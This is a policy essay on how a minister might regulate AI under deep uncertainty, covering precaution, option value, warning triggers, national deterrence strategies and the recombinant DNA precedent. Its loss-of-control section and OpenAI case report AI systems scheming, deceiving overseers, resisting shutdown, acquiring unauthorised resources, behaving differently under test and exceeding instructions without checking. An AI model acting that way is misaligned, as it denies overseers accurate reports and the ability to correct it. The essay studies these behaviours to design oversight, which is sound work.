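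Precaution can also have a worst case. Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle would forbid every option, because regulation carries risks too. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and electricity became more expensive. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led people to heat their homes less, which caused at least 1,280 additional deaths in 21 cities by 2014. They concluded that the higher prices killed more people than the accident had.

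A strict AI licensing rule might keep better defensive software from hospitals, slow medical research or help a less careful country take the lead. If these effects raised licensing's loss in the dangerous future from £20 billion to £150 billion, monitoring would have the better worst case. People who favour maximin for AI therefore have to look as hard for ways their own measure could go badly as for dangers from AI.

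Robust satisficing is meant to avoid both extremes by choosing the measure that does well enough across the widest range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that it avoids relying on probabilities. Counting futures treats each one as equally important, so the answer can depend on how analysts divide them up. If the minister requires a net benefit of at least £25 billion, monitoring passes in two of her three futures and the halt in one. If her officials split the dangerous future into three, for criminals, a foreign state and a rogue agent, the halt passes in three of five and monitoring still passes in two, so the halt comes out ahead even though nothing about the world has changed.

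To avoid this problem, Mogensen and Thorstad explore counting the probability estimates that the evidence allows instead of counting futures. If no single estimate is correct, counting them isn't the same as assigning a probability to each. They are unsure whether this argument will persuade people, and it doesn't apply to counting futures, because exactly one future will happen. They also note that robust satisficing has no real track record, because its first uses concern decisions whose results will take decades to appear. The case for it therefore depends on whether it seems reasonable in theory.

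They make a better case for using a fixed threshold against catastrophe. If an unstoppable runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the Earth uninhabitable, every available policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe. The minister could use a threshold to rule out measures that risk too much, then compare the rest by expected value. With a £100 billion limit on losses, she would rule out having no new rules and choose monitoring at any odds her advisers have suggested. With a £50 billion limit, she would choose licensing at the same odds. Setting the limit is therefore the most important decision in the comparison, and it would be better to debate it in Parliament than to settle it in a spreadsheet.

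## Hedging with early measures, open options and triggers

Monitoring with rules held ready did well in the minister's comparison only because the figures were based on the assumption that officials would notice the danger and act before most of the harm happened. If her officials can't get access to new models, or Parliament takes two years to approve the restrictions, the result will be much the same as having no new rules. She therefore has to decide which protections to pay for now, which to prepare for later, and what would make her use the prepared ones.

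### Three kinds of hedge

Some early measures, such as training hospital staff to work on paper, are useful in every future on her list. Others are insurance, which helps only if something goes badly wrong. A hospital that keeps a reserve of clean computers off its network pays for them every year but gets no benefit until there is an attack. A third group consists of options, such as the power to restrict open-weight releases, that let the government act later without acting today.

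In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh suggests that the American government create a registry of where powerful AI chips are and who owns them. He also suggests developing equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones, with a plan for installing it quickly. Both options would help the United States and China check on each other if they later agreed to slow down, and neither would limit anybody now. They lose value over time because the world's stock of chips keeps growing and China is building its own supply chain. An option may therefore need early funding even if nobody expects to use it soon.

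It helps to be honest about which kind of hedge a measure is. If an official wins funding for the reserve computers by calling them useful in every future, the Treasury will ask after five quiet years what they have been used for. An official who presented them as insurance from the start can answer that they were meant for an emergency that has not happened.

### What a no-regret measure costs

In September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry and research met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports strong agreement among them on taking "no-regrets" actions, which don't require confident predictions about AI. Its policy options include independent government testing of AI models, more war games and contingency plans, channels for developers to share information about risks, and a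 coordination hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* also describes a search for "no regret" investments, and concludes that governments must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives.

People agree on lists of no-regret measures more easily before anyone attaches a price to them. To count as no-regret, a measure has to be worth its cost, not just somewhat useful, even if AI progress slows and little goes wrong. The people who pay for it may also be different from the people who benefit.

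Taxpayers fund government testing, and it draws experts away from other departments, which have few because AI companies pay far more than governments do. Marsh adds that a government with more AI expertise might become better at passing bad rules or taking control of the industry, but considers this a minor drawback. Sharing information takes developers' staff time, which is harder for a small firm to spare, and a government database of dangerous findings would attract spies.

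If 200,000 hospital staff each spend half a day training for computer failures, hospitals lose 100,000 working days and have to postpone patients' appointments. The minister can check whether that is worthwhile without any view about AI, by looking up how often hospital computers fail for ordinary reasons and how much harm each failure does. If training would prevent more harm in those failures alone than the postponed appointments cause, it is a no-regret measure. Otherwise it may still be good insurance against a worst case involving AI.

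### What waiting is worth

The case for keeping options open rests on an argument from economics. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Building it would destroy the old forests permanently, whereas planners who waited could still build it later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached the same idea independently. Planners who treat the average of the possible outcomes as certain will make irreversible choices too often, even if they aren't averse to risk, because they ignore the chance to learn something before they commit.

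Suppose the minister must decide whether to allow the irreversible release of an AI model. If the model is safe, the country gains 10 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, the country loses 100 in total. The chance of harm is 10 percent. Releasing it now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100, which is 8. If she waits one period and learns by then whether the model is safe, she will release it only if it is, and the country will gain 10 in the second period. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 10, or 9.

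If she learned nothing by waiting, releasing the model one period late would be worth 9 − 10, or −1, so she would do better not to release it at all, which is worth 0. The prospect of learning therefore raises the value of waiting from 0 to 9. Economists call this increase quasi-option value, and the OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as the conditions for it.

Real tests miss some harmful models. Let q be the probability that the tests reveal a harmful model during the wait, and assume that they never raise a false alarm. A harmful model then gets through with probability 0.1 × (1 − q) and causes a loss of 100, so waiting is worth 9 − 10(1 − q), or 10q − 1. (If that is negative, she doesn't release the model and gets zero.) Releasing immediately is worth 8, so in this example waiting is better only if the tests catch more than 90% of harmful models. If they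 catch half, waiting is worth 4, half as much as releasing immediately.

Whether to wait also depends on the chance of harm. For the adviser who puts it at 1 percent, an immediate release is worth 18.8, and waiting for a perfect test is worth only 9.9. For the adviser who puts it at 30 percent, an immediate release is worth −16. That adviser would refuse an immediate release anyway, so waiting loses nothing, even if the test is poor. With a perfect test, releasing immediately and waiting are worth the same when the chance of harm is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

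It also matters where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. This is partly true of AI, since researchers can study a model in a laboratory, but some dangers appear only when many people use it. In that case a small trial may be better than waiting. Suppose a company first releases the model to a tenth of its users, with a tenth of the gains and losses, and can withdraw it if it proves harmful:

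| Choice | Result if safe (90%) | Result if harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −100 | 8 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing and release | 10 | −100 | −1 |
| Run a small trial that reveals the truth | 11 | −10 | 8.9 |

The trial does almost as well as waiting for perfect information, and doesn't require anyone to discover the danger in a laboratory. A company can run a trial with a model that it keeps on its own computers, but not with an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw the downloaded copies. This is a reason for the draft rule to require more evidence before an open-weight release than before a closed one.

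In the example the minister controls the release. Without a rule, the developer controls it, and irreversible releases go ahead while the minister waits for evidence. To keep the choice open, she needs at least a temporary power to delay a release. But regulation can also be hard to undo. The OECD notes that spending on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, is an irreversible commitment too. A company that moves its research laboratory abroad because of the draft rule may not come back if Parliament repeals it.

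In an all-or-nothing decision like this one, the prospect of learning can only strengthen the case for waiting, but that isn't always true when a government can choose how much to commit. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

A government that keeps its options open can also make other people wait. Companies face a similar choice when deciding whether to build a factory, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares the theory of such investments with work on preserving land. According to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, stable and credible policy may do more to encourage investment than tax incentives or interest rates. If the minister can restrict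 AI models whenever she likes, a hospital supplier may put off building anything that depends on one. She can reduce such delays by publishing the conditions under which she would restrict them.

### Fixing the trigger in advance

Assumption-Based Planning is a method for choosing such conditions. RAND researchers developed it for the US Army around 1990, when the Soviet threat behind most of the army's plans was disappearing. Planners list a plan's assumptions and pick out those that could fail during the plan's lifetime and would ruin it if they did. For each one, they choose a signpost, an observable sign that the assumption is failing. They also look for shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

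The minister's plan might assume that open-weight models stay at least a year behind the best closed ones, giving hospitals a year to fix any weakness a new closed model can exploit. The signpost could be an independent test in which an open-weight model breaks into a copy of a hospital network less than six months after the first closed model did. As a shaping action, she could ask developers to share dangerous findings with hospital software suppliers before release. As a hedging action, she could draft the order restricting open-weight releases and have hospitals practise disconnecting their networks, so that officials already know what to do if the test gives that result.

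In 2013, Dutch researchers led by Marjolijn Haasnoot published Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, a method that extends this idea to a series of measures and is designed for problems such as rising seas. Planners estimate the conditions under which each measure stops meeting its goal, then map which other measures they could switch to at that point. The map also shows which choices rule out later ones. England's Environment Agency plans for the Thames in a similar way. It expects the Thames Barrier to protect London until about 2070, and intends to decide by 2040 what should come next, because a replacement would take decades to design and build.

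A trigger has to come early enough to leave time to respond before the point of failure. For AI, that can mean acting well in advance. If a dangerous capability doubles every four months and new restrictions take 12 months to pass and enforce, the capability will grow eightfold before they take effect. A minister would therefore have to act when it reached one-eighth of the level she considered dangerous, or one-sixteenth if officials needed another four months to confirm the test results. At that stage the models would look harmless, and companies would have a good case that she was overreacting. It would be better to create the option now by passing a law that lets her impose the restrictions by order in a month instead of a year.

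### Warning signs for loss of control

Loss of control of AI is hard to monitor because nobody knows what its early stages would look like. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It separates indicators, which are behaviours that could signal loss of control, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours.

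They propose seven indicators. Four concern how a system treats the people in charge of it: scheming, deception, manipulation, and efforts to avoid shutdown or correction. A fifth is acquiring resources, such as computer access, without permission. The last two can arise without anything like intent. A system may have learned a goal that worked in training but causes harm in new situations, or its behaviour may slowly get worse over repeated updates and use.

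The evidence for these behaviours sets a warning level from 0 to 5. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave concrete countermeasures to later publications, so the last column of this table gives invented examples of actions that the minister could attach to each level for hospitals:

| Level | Evidence | Possible action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None in research, testing or real use | Keep testing |
| 1 | Only in research or controlled tests | Repeat the tests on models that hospitals use |
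| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to one indicator | Require suppliers to report incidents within days |
| 3 | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern | Take away AI agents' access to critical systems |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment, measurable harm | Disconnect the affected agents |
| 5 | Controls fail and harm is large | Run hospitals without networks |

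Without that last column, officials would know that a level had been reached but have no agreed response. The levels would also need tighter definitions before being written into law, since two officials could disagree about whether the same five incidents were isolated or formed a pattern. A ministry could instead set a threshold number of confirmed incidents within three months. It would then have to allow for changes in reporting, because a new duty to report would raise the count even if AI systems behaved no worse.

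Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators had appeared in real deployments as well as in research by February 2026. The world had therefore already passed level 1 when they published the scale. Level 4 includes measurable harm and level 5 leaves few ways to contain it, so the useful triggers are at levels 2 and 3. One documented behaviour is that some AI systems act differently when they detect a test. This makes the whole scale less reliable, because if they do so successfully, the evidence will look better than it should.

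### OpenAI's triggers in 2026

AI companies have their own triggers, usually called if-then commitments. A company promises to add certain safeguards or to stop if a model reaches a certain capability. OpenAI applied one in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After internal tests of its upcoming Astra model, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level for cyber attacks. A model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

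OpenAI was sensible to act when it couldn't rule the danger out, because waiting for proof would have used up time. But the trigger led to more safeguards, and OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, within about a month. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it was the first model the company had rated critical. A minister who reads that a company has a "critical" threshold could easily assume that the company won't sell a model above that threshold.

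OpenAI had also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In its account of the preparations for Astra, OpenAI says it used the time to better isolate its training systems and expand monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Such pauses address a danger that a rule about public release would not cover, since a model can do damage while it is still in training.

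On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. A tendency to exceed instructions is especially dangerous in a model that people would leave to work alone.

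So a company's safety standard can stop a finished product shortly before launch. The case also undermines the assumption that each version will behave better than the last. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Officials who skipped tests of the next version because of that improvement would have missed the problem.

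The decision is weaker evidence that such standards will hold when a company has more to lose by keeping them. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation, so it had new products to sell. A company with no recent model and a rival about to overtake it would be under far more pressure. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself, so outsiders have to trust that it set the standard before it saw the results. The outside tests in the minister's draft rule would solve this problem if the testers got access early enough.

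### Rival national strategies

Countries hedge against each other's AI as well as against accidents. The most aggressive proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project if it expected the rival to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a model's training to destroying data centres. If each side knows this, neither should try for a monopoly. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

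In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics of MAIM. They argue that a race to superintelligence would tempt countries to attack each other with or without MAIM, and that the proposal reduces the danger by adding talks about red lines, gradual steps of escalation and inspections. Their main red line is AI research that runs entirely without people. They expect superintelligence to take months or years longer, which would leave time to respond. They also think a red line can work without being exact. The United States hasn't defined which cyberattacks might lead to a nuclear response, yet no rival has tested the limit by taking down its power grid.

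Mazarr replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A country close to superintelligence would also have a reason to rush to finish before the attack came. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that rivals' progress is hard to observe. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which has a clear red line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, finds in *Refining MAIM* that MAIM doesn't yet meet the established conditions for deterrence.

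Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a race would be dangerous without their proposal, but this doesn't show that announcing a threat of sabotage would make it less dangerous. The comparison with the power grid is weak, because everyone would notice a national blackout at once, whereas AI could take over research gradually inside one company's data centres. That shift is hard to observe, yet it would be the trigger for an action that could start a war.

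*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to get through the arrival of AGI safely, whoever builds it first. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Because the strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it, it is useful across many futures and doesn't require guessing when AGI will arrive or getting China's agreement. However, because it leaves the pace of development alone, it does little to prevent an American or Chinese company from losing control of its own system. It also can't work if the first country to reach AGI quickly gains an advantage that nobody can counter.

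Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", involves more diplomacy. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each kept investing in AI, monitored the other's progress and prepared its society to withstand AI-related harm. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that neither country faces a sudden choice between attack and defeat. If that is wrong, promises between distrustful rivals would be under the most strain when they mattered most. Mazarr accepts that leaders' views could change if a single decisive threshold appeared.

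Jackson (2026) makes an economic case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. Countries that adopt AI will have accidents, and how they fare over time depends on how much of the benefit is left after paying for them. In an illustration, the runner-up in the race to advanced AI starts later but has 5 percent lower accident costs, and eventually overtakes the winner.

How long this takes depends heavily on how much is lost to accidents. Suppose AI brings each country 100 a year, the winner loses 90 of that to accidents, and the winner starts two years early. The winner nets 10 a year and is 20 ahead when the runner-up begins. The runner-up loses 85.5 a year to accidents, so it nets 14.5 and catches up in about four and a half years. But if the winner loses only 20 a year, its lead is 160 and the runner-up gains just 1 a year, so catching up takes 160 years. Jackson's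 argument is therefore strongest in futures where accidents cancel out most of the benefit. It also assumes that the winner doesn't use its lead to hold the others back. Even so, a country like Britain, which is unlikely to finish first, can build resilience without anyone else's permission.

Each strategy depends on an assumption that a government could monitor with Assumption-Based Planning. The signs in this table are suggestions, not part of the original proposals:

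| Strategy | What it assumes | A sign that the assumption is failing |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Rivals can see and reach each other's AI projects | Training moves to hidden or heavily protected sites |
| AGI Rideout | Others can counter the leader's new capabilities in time | New AI weapons appear faster than defences against them |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Progress is gradual and uneven | One country pulls far ahead in many fields at once |
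| Jackson's resilience | AI accidents are costly but survivable | Damage spreads between industries faster than anyone can contain it |

These strategies also conflict. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and protect its AI facilities so that nobody can disable them in a first strike. MAIM requires that rivals be able to disable them, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting them in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. If an American company moved its data centres underground, Chinese officials couldn't easily tell whether it feared sabotage or was preparing to race ahead.

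Marsh sees the same difficulty in measures that strengthen the American position in case talks with China fail. They might push China towards an agreement, or they might make the United States less interested in one and China more afraid. Marsh prefers measures that keep an agreement possible, such as the chip registry. A registry, unlike training nurses to work on paper, could still look hostile. If one country drew it up in secret, the other might take it for a list of targets, so it would be wise to tell the other side about it early and offer to exchange data.

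### How triggers and hedges fail

Officials can learn too late that a trigger has been met because they can't see the evidence. If a company discovers a dangerous behaviour in a model that only its own staff use, the draft rule's pre-release tests may not set off the trigger until months later. The minister could require developers to report certain test results when they get them, and check the reports with occasional inspections.

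The people who set a trigger can also move it when it becomes inconvenient, especially if they would bear the burden of acting on it. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This is partly reasonable, because one careful company can't prevent a danger that another has already released. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can give all the others grounds to loosen their standards. Sometimes a threshold should change, for instance when developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The minister could let an independent body change it, with published reasons and a delay before any relaxation takes effect.

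Companies may find legal ways around a threshold. If the draft rule covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a developer can stop just below that amount and improve the model by other means. Using several indicators makes this harder, as do tests whose exact content the developer doesn't know. But with too many indicators, one will nearly always be triggered, and officials will learn to ignore the warnings.

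Small measures can also take the place of a decision the government needs to make. The minister could set up a testing team, run two exercises a year and open a telephone line to Beijing, and still not have decided whether anyone may publish a model that can shut down hospitals. Each measure would be defensible and would give her colleagues a reason to say that the government was already acting. Meanwhile, open-weight releases, which she can't reverse, would continue. She could guard against this by putting a deadline in the law as well as a trigger. If nothing had set off the trigger within a year, she would have to either use her power over open-weight releases or explain to Parliament why she hadn't.

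## Leaving room for research and innovation

Taxpayers fund many of the minister's hedges, but her draft rule would burden others, including university groups that study open-weight models and start-ups that can't afford months of safety tests. Half her advisers raised this objection at the start. In the 1970s, biologists restricted their own experiments because of a danger nobody had observed, then later lifted most of the restrictions. Their experience is the fullest precedent for a worst-case rule that left room for research.

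### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different sources, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. After a colleague telephoned to object, Berg postponed that part of the work (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

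By 1973 a new enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from almost any two species. In July 1974 Berg and a group of colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they didn't already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Many scientists doubted the danger was real, but Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed the pause.

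In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end a pause on some genetic engineering experiments. They had little data on the risks, and the experiments they feared were the ones that would have provided more. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted a way around this called biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists about their possible liability and predicted that the government would step in, which made them keener to agree on their own rules. The next morning they voted to resume most of the work with safeguards. Four or five people voted against, including James Watson, who had helped to launch the pause.

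### Matching containment to presumed danger

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in the summer of 1976. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that they banned some experiments and gave every other kind a required level of physical containment:

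| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows inward throughout the laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves |

A second scale, from EK1 to EK3, covered biological containment. EK1 meant a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For the higher levels, researchers had to weaken the bacteria further, for instance by making them sensitive to sunlight, and submit data to NIH on how well they survived. For some experiments, a scientist could use weaker bacteria to make up for a less secure laboratory.

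The NIH guidelines were binding only on institutions that took federal money. Congress considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Private companies therefore followed the guidelines voluntarily unless a state or town required them to. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to P3 and P4 work while a panel of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The panel then recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few additions.

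Even supporters of the guidelines worried that they would be hard to change. In 1976 the Federation of American Scientists described a fear that officials would turn them into rigid regulations, which would seem contradictory as research progressed and lead to a "quiet scientific revolt".

NIH took time to loosen its rules for recombinant DNA research. Experts agreed at a workshop in June 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of E. coli was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. NIH issued relaxed guidelines 18 months later, after several rounds of public comment. The new version lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted some entirely. It also set up a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose one, NIH published it for at least 30 days of comment, a committee that included non-scientists discussed it in public, and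 an official made the decision. NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months.

### Trying to cause the accident

NIH scientists also tried to make the feared accident happen. Time's *DOOMSDAY* described a sealed laboratory in a trailer behind barbed wire, where researchers would soon begin "worst case" experiments with animal tumour viruses. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can give rodents tumours. They wanted to know whether bacteria carrying the virus's genes could infect an animal.

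For comparison, they needed to know what the viral DNA could do without any bacteria. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less effective than the whole virus at infecting mice, though the average infective dose was a thousandth of a microgram or less. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, around a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

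The team then put the complete polyoma genome into weakened *E. coli* on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. None of the mice became infected. In other tests, some recombinant DNA did infect mice after injection, for example when a virus that normally attacks bacteria carried two copies of the polyoma genome end to end. Critics pointed out that this gave polyoma a new way into an animal. Supporters replied that polyoma was far less infectious in this form than as an ordinary virus, which laboratories already handled with less protection.

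The supporters had the better argument about the rules, since it made little sense to guard the weaker form more strictly. The experiment was also well designed. The researchers made the accident as likely as they could by using a very infectious virus, its entire genome and a susceptible animal, so a negative result was also evidence against milder versions of the feared accident. It was weaker evidence about other viruses or other kinds of bacteria. The main results were published in 1979, after the first big relaxation of the rules, which had relied more on expert judgement.

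### What AI lacks

*Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004), written by the meeting's organiser, attributes the meeting's success largely to public trust. The scientists with the most to gain from the experiments raised the alarm themselves, before any settled opposition had formed. NIH could also withhold money from a laboratory that broke the rules, and high-containment P4 laboratories let researchers study a danger without exposing the public to it. The procedure for revising the guidelines mattered just as much, because scientists could accept strict rules more easily if they expected new evidence to lead to looser ones.

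Berg and Singer report that after 20 years, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and millions had been done with no known harm to public health. This suggests that the original fears were mistaken, but it doesn't show that the pause was a mistake, because nobody knew in 1974 whether the experiments were safe.

Some AI developers have also warned about their own work. But they compete for customers and investors, and no single funder can cut off funding to all of them. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for disputes involving economic self-interest or deep conflicts of values, and AI involves both.

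AI models are also harder to contain. A developer can test a model on computers with no outside connection, but people want AI agents to use the internet, send messages and run other software. The nearest equivalent of a weakened bacterium is a model that runs only on its developer's machines, since the developer can shut it down. If the model is open-weight, the developer can't shut down the copies other people have downloaded. Biologists could study the same strain of *E. coli* for decades, whereas a careful study of an AI model may come out after the model's successor does.

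AI researchers can still copy the polyoma design. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney proposes a "frontier capabilities observatory" that would use large amounts of computing power to test how capable the strongest models are at dangerous tasks under controlled conditions. For the hospital scenario, testers would remove a model's safeguards, give it good tools and weeks to work, and run it against a sealed copy of a hospital network. If it still failed, the minister would have some reason to relax the rule for that model, provided the testers could show that the result reflected its full capability.

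### Keeping the rule narrow

The simplest way to protect small developers is to exempt them with a threshold. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its R1 system, one of the best of its time. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) conclude that legislators should let a regulator define which models count as frontier models, because changing a law takes too long. But companies near the threshold then can't be sure whether the rules will cover them next year.

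California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A state department must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. The revenue test spares start-ups most of the duties, but it would do the same for a small company with a dangerous model. A threshold based on capability would match the danger more closely, but someone has to test a model to know whether it applies. The minister could therefore use computing power to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide which of them have further duties.

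The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. But the developer can present evidence that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the European Commission can then lift the classification. This gives companies a reason to produce safety evidence, as NIH did for scientists when it accepted data on weakened bacteria. The approach works only if the regulator can judge the evidence and says beforehand what would be enough.

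Laws often exempt research, but this can leave dangerous work unregulated. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into use, except for testing in real-world conditions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, exempts universities' academic research. The recombinant DNA guidelines, by contrast, regulated research and left industry to comply voluntarily, because people thought the danger was in the laboratory. Exempting research adds little risk if the minister's fear is a product that gives patients bad advice. But if she fears an agent that escapes during training, the exemption would cover the period when the danger is greatest. She could exempt work on small models and on models that are already public, while still regulating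 the largest training runs, whatever their purpose.

Governments have set up regulatory sandboxes for products that need real users. In a sandbox, a company tests its product under supervision while the regulator relaxes some rules. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the agreed plan in good faith won't be fined for breaking the Act, but it still has to compensate anyone it harms. Small companies get priority and normally pay nothing. Every EU country was supposed to have a sandbox running by August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to push the deadline back a year. Texas allows sandbox tests of up to 36 months.

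Utah has gone further by letting a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system works on its own. This trial will catch common mistakes, but if the system made a serious error once in 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78 percent chance of seeing none in the first 250. The state therefore needs to keep checking a sample of renewals after the doctors' review ends.

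Developers can also release a general-purpose model in stages. Anthropic found in 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model could discover thousands of unknown software flaws, and gave it first to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. Winter and Bullock note that a public release without warning would probably have been legal. A rule could require this kind of head start for defenders without banning the model. Early access also gives companies an advantage over their competitors, so someone other than the developer should have a say in who gets it.

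The last device is an expiry date, which prompts legislators to look at a rule again. Utah's 2024 AI law was due to expire in May 2025, and the legislature extended it to July 2027. But legislators often don't act, and Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A useful rule with an expiry date can lapse because nobody found time to renew it, while an obsolete rule without one stays in force. Legislators can restore a lapsed reporting duty the following year. If a restriction on open-weight releases lapsed for a month, however, companies could publish models that nobody could recall, so the minister would do better to require a review of that part of her rule than to have it expire automatically.

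### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, would avoid most of these design problems by postponing heavy rules. Under their strategy, "radical optionality", governments avoid overregulating now while they build the ability to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock assume that within ten years AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows how. They also assume that governments will have to oversee such a technology in some way, and that preparing to do so takes years.

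Winter and Bullock want developers to report safety test results and security measures to the government, and to publish information that is less sensitive. Independent auditors would check whether companies follow their own safety plans. The law would protect employees who warn officials about serious dangers, even if the company has broken no law. Governments would also test models themselves, hire many more experts, help companies guard against theft, and write rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met. Winter and Bullock opposed the 2025 proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for up to ten years, because it would have removed options without putting a federal law in their place. The Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1.

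The "radical" part of the proposal is its budget. Its argument is that governments should spend almost unlimited money and effort on such preparation, because even a 5 percent chance that a measure helps would justify its cost. The value of keeping options open supports the general idea, but the argument for the spending would also justify opposing policies, since supporters of a halt and supporters of racing ahead could both claim a 5 percent chance of helping.

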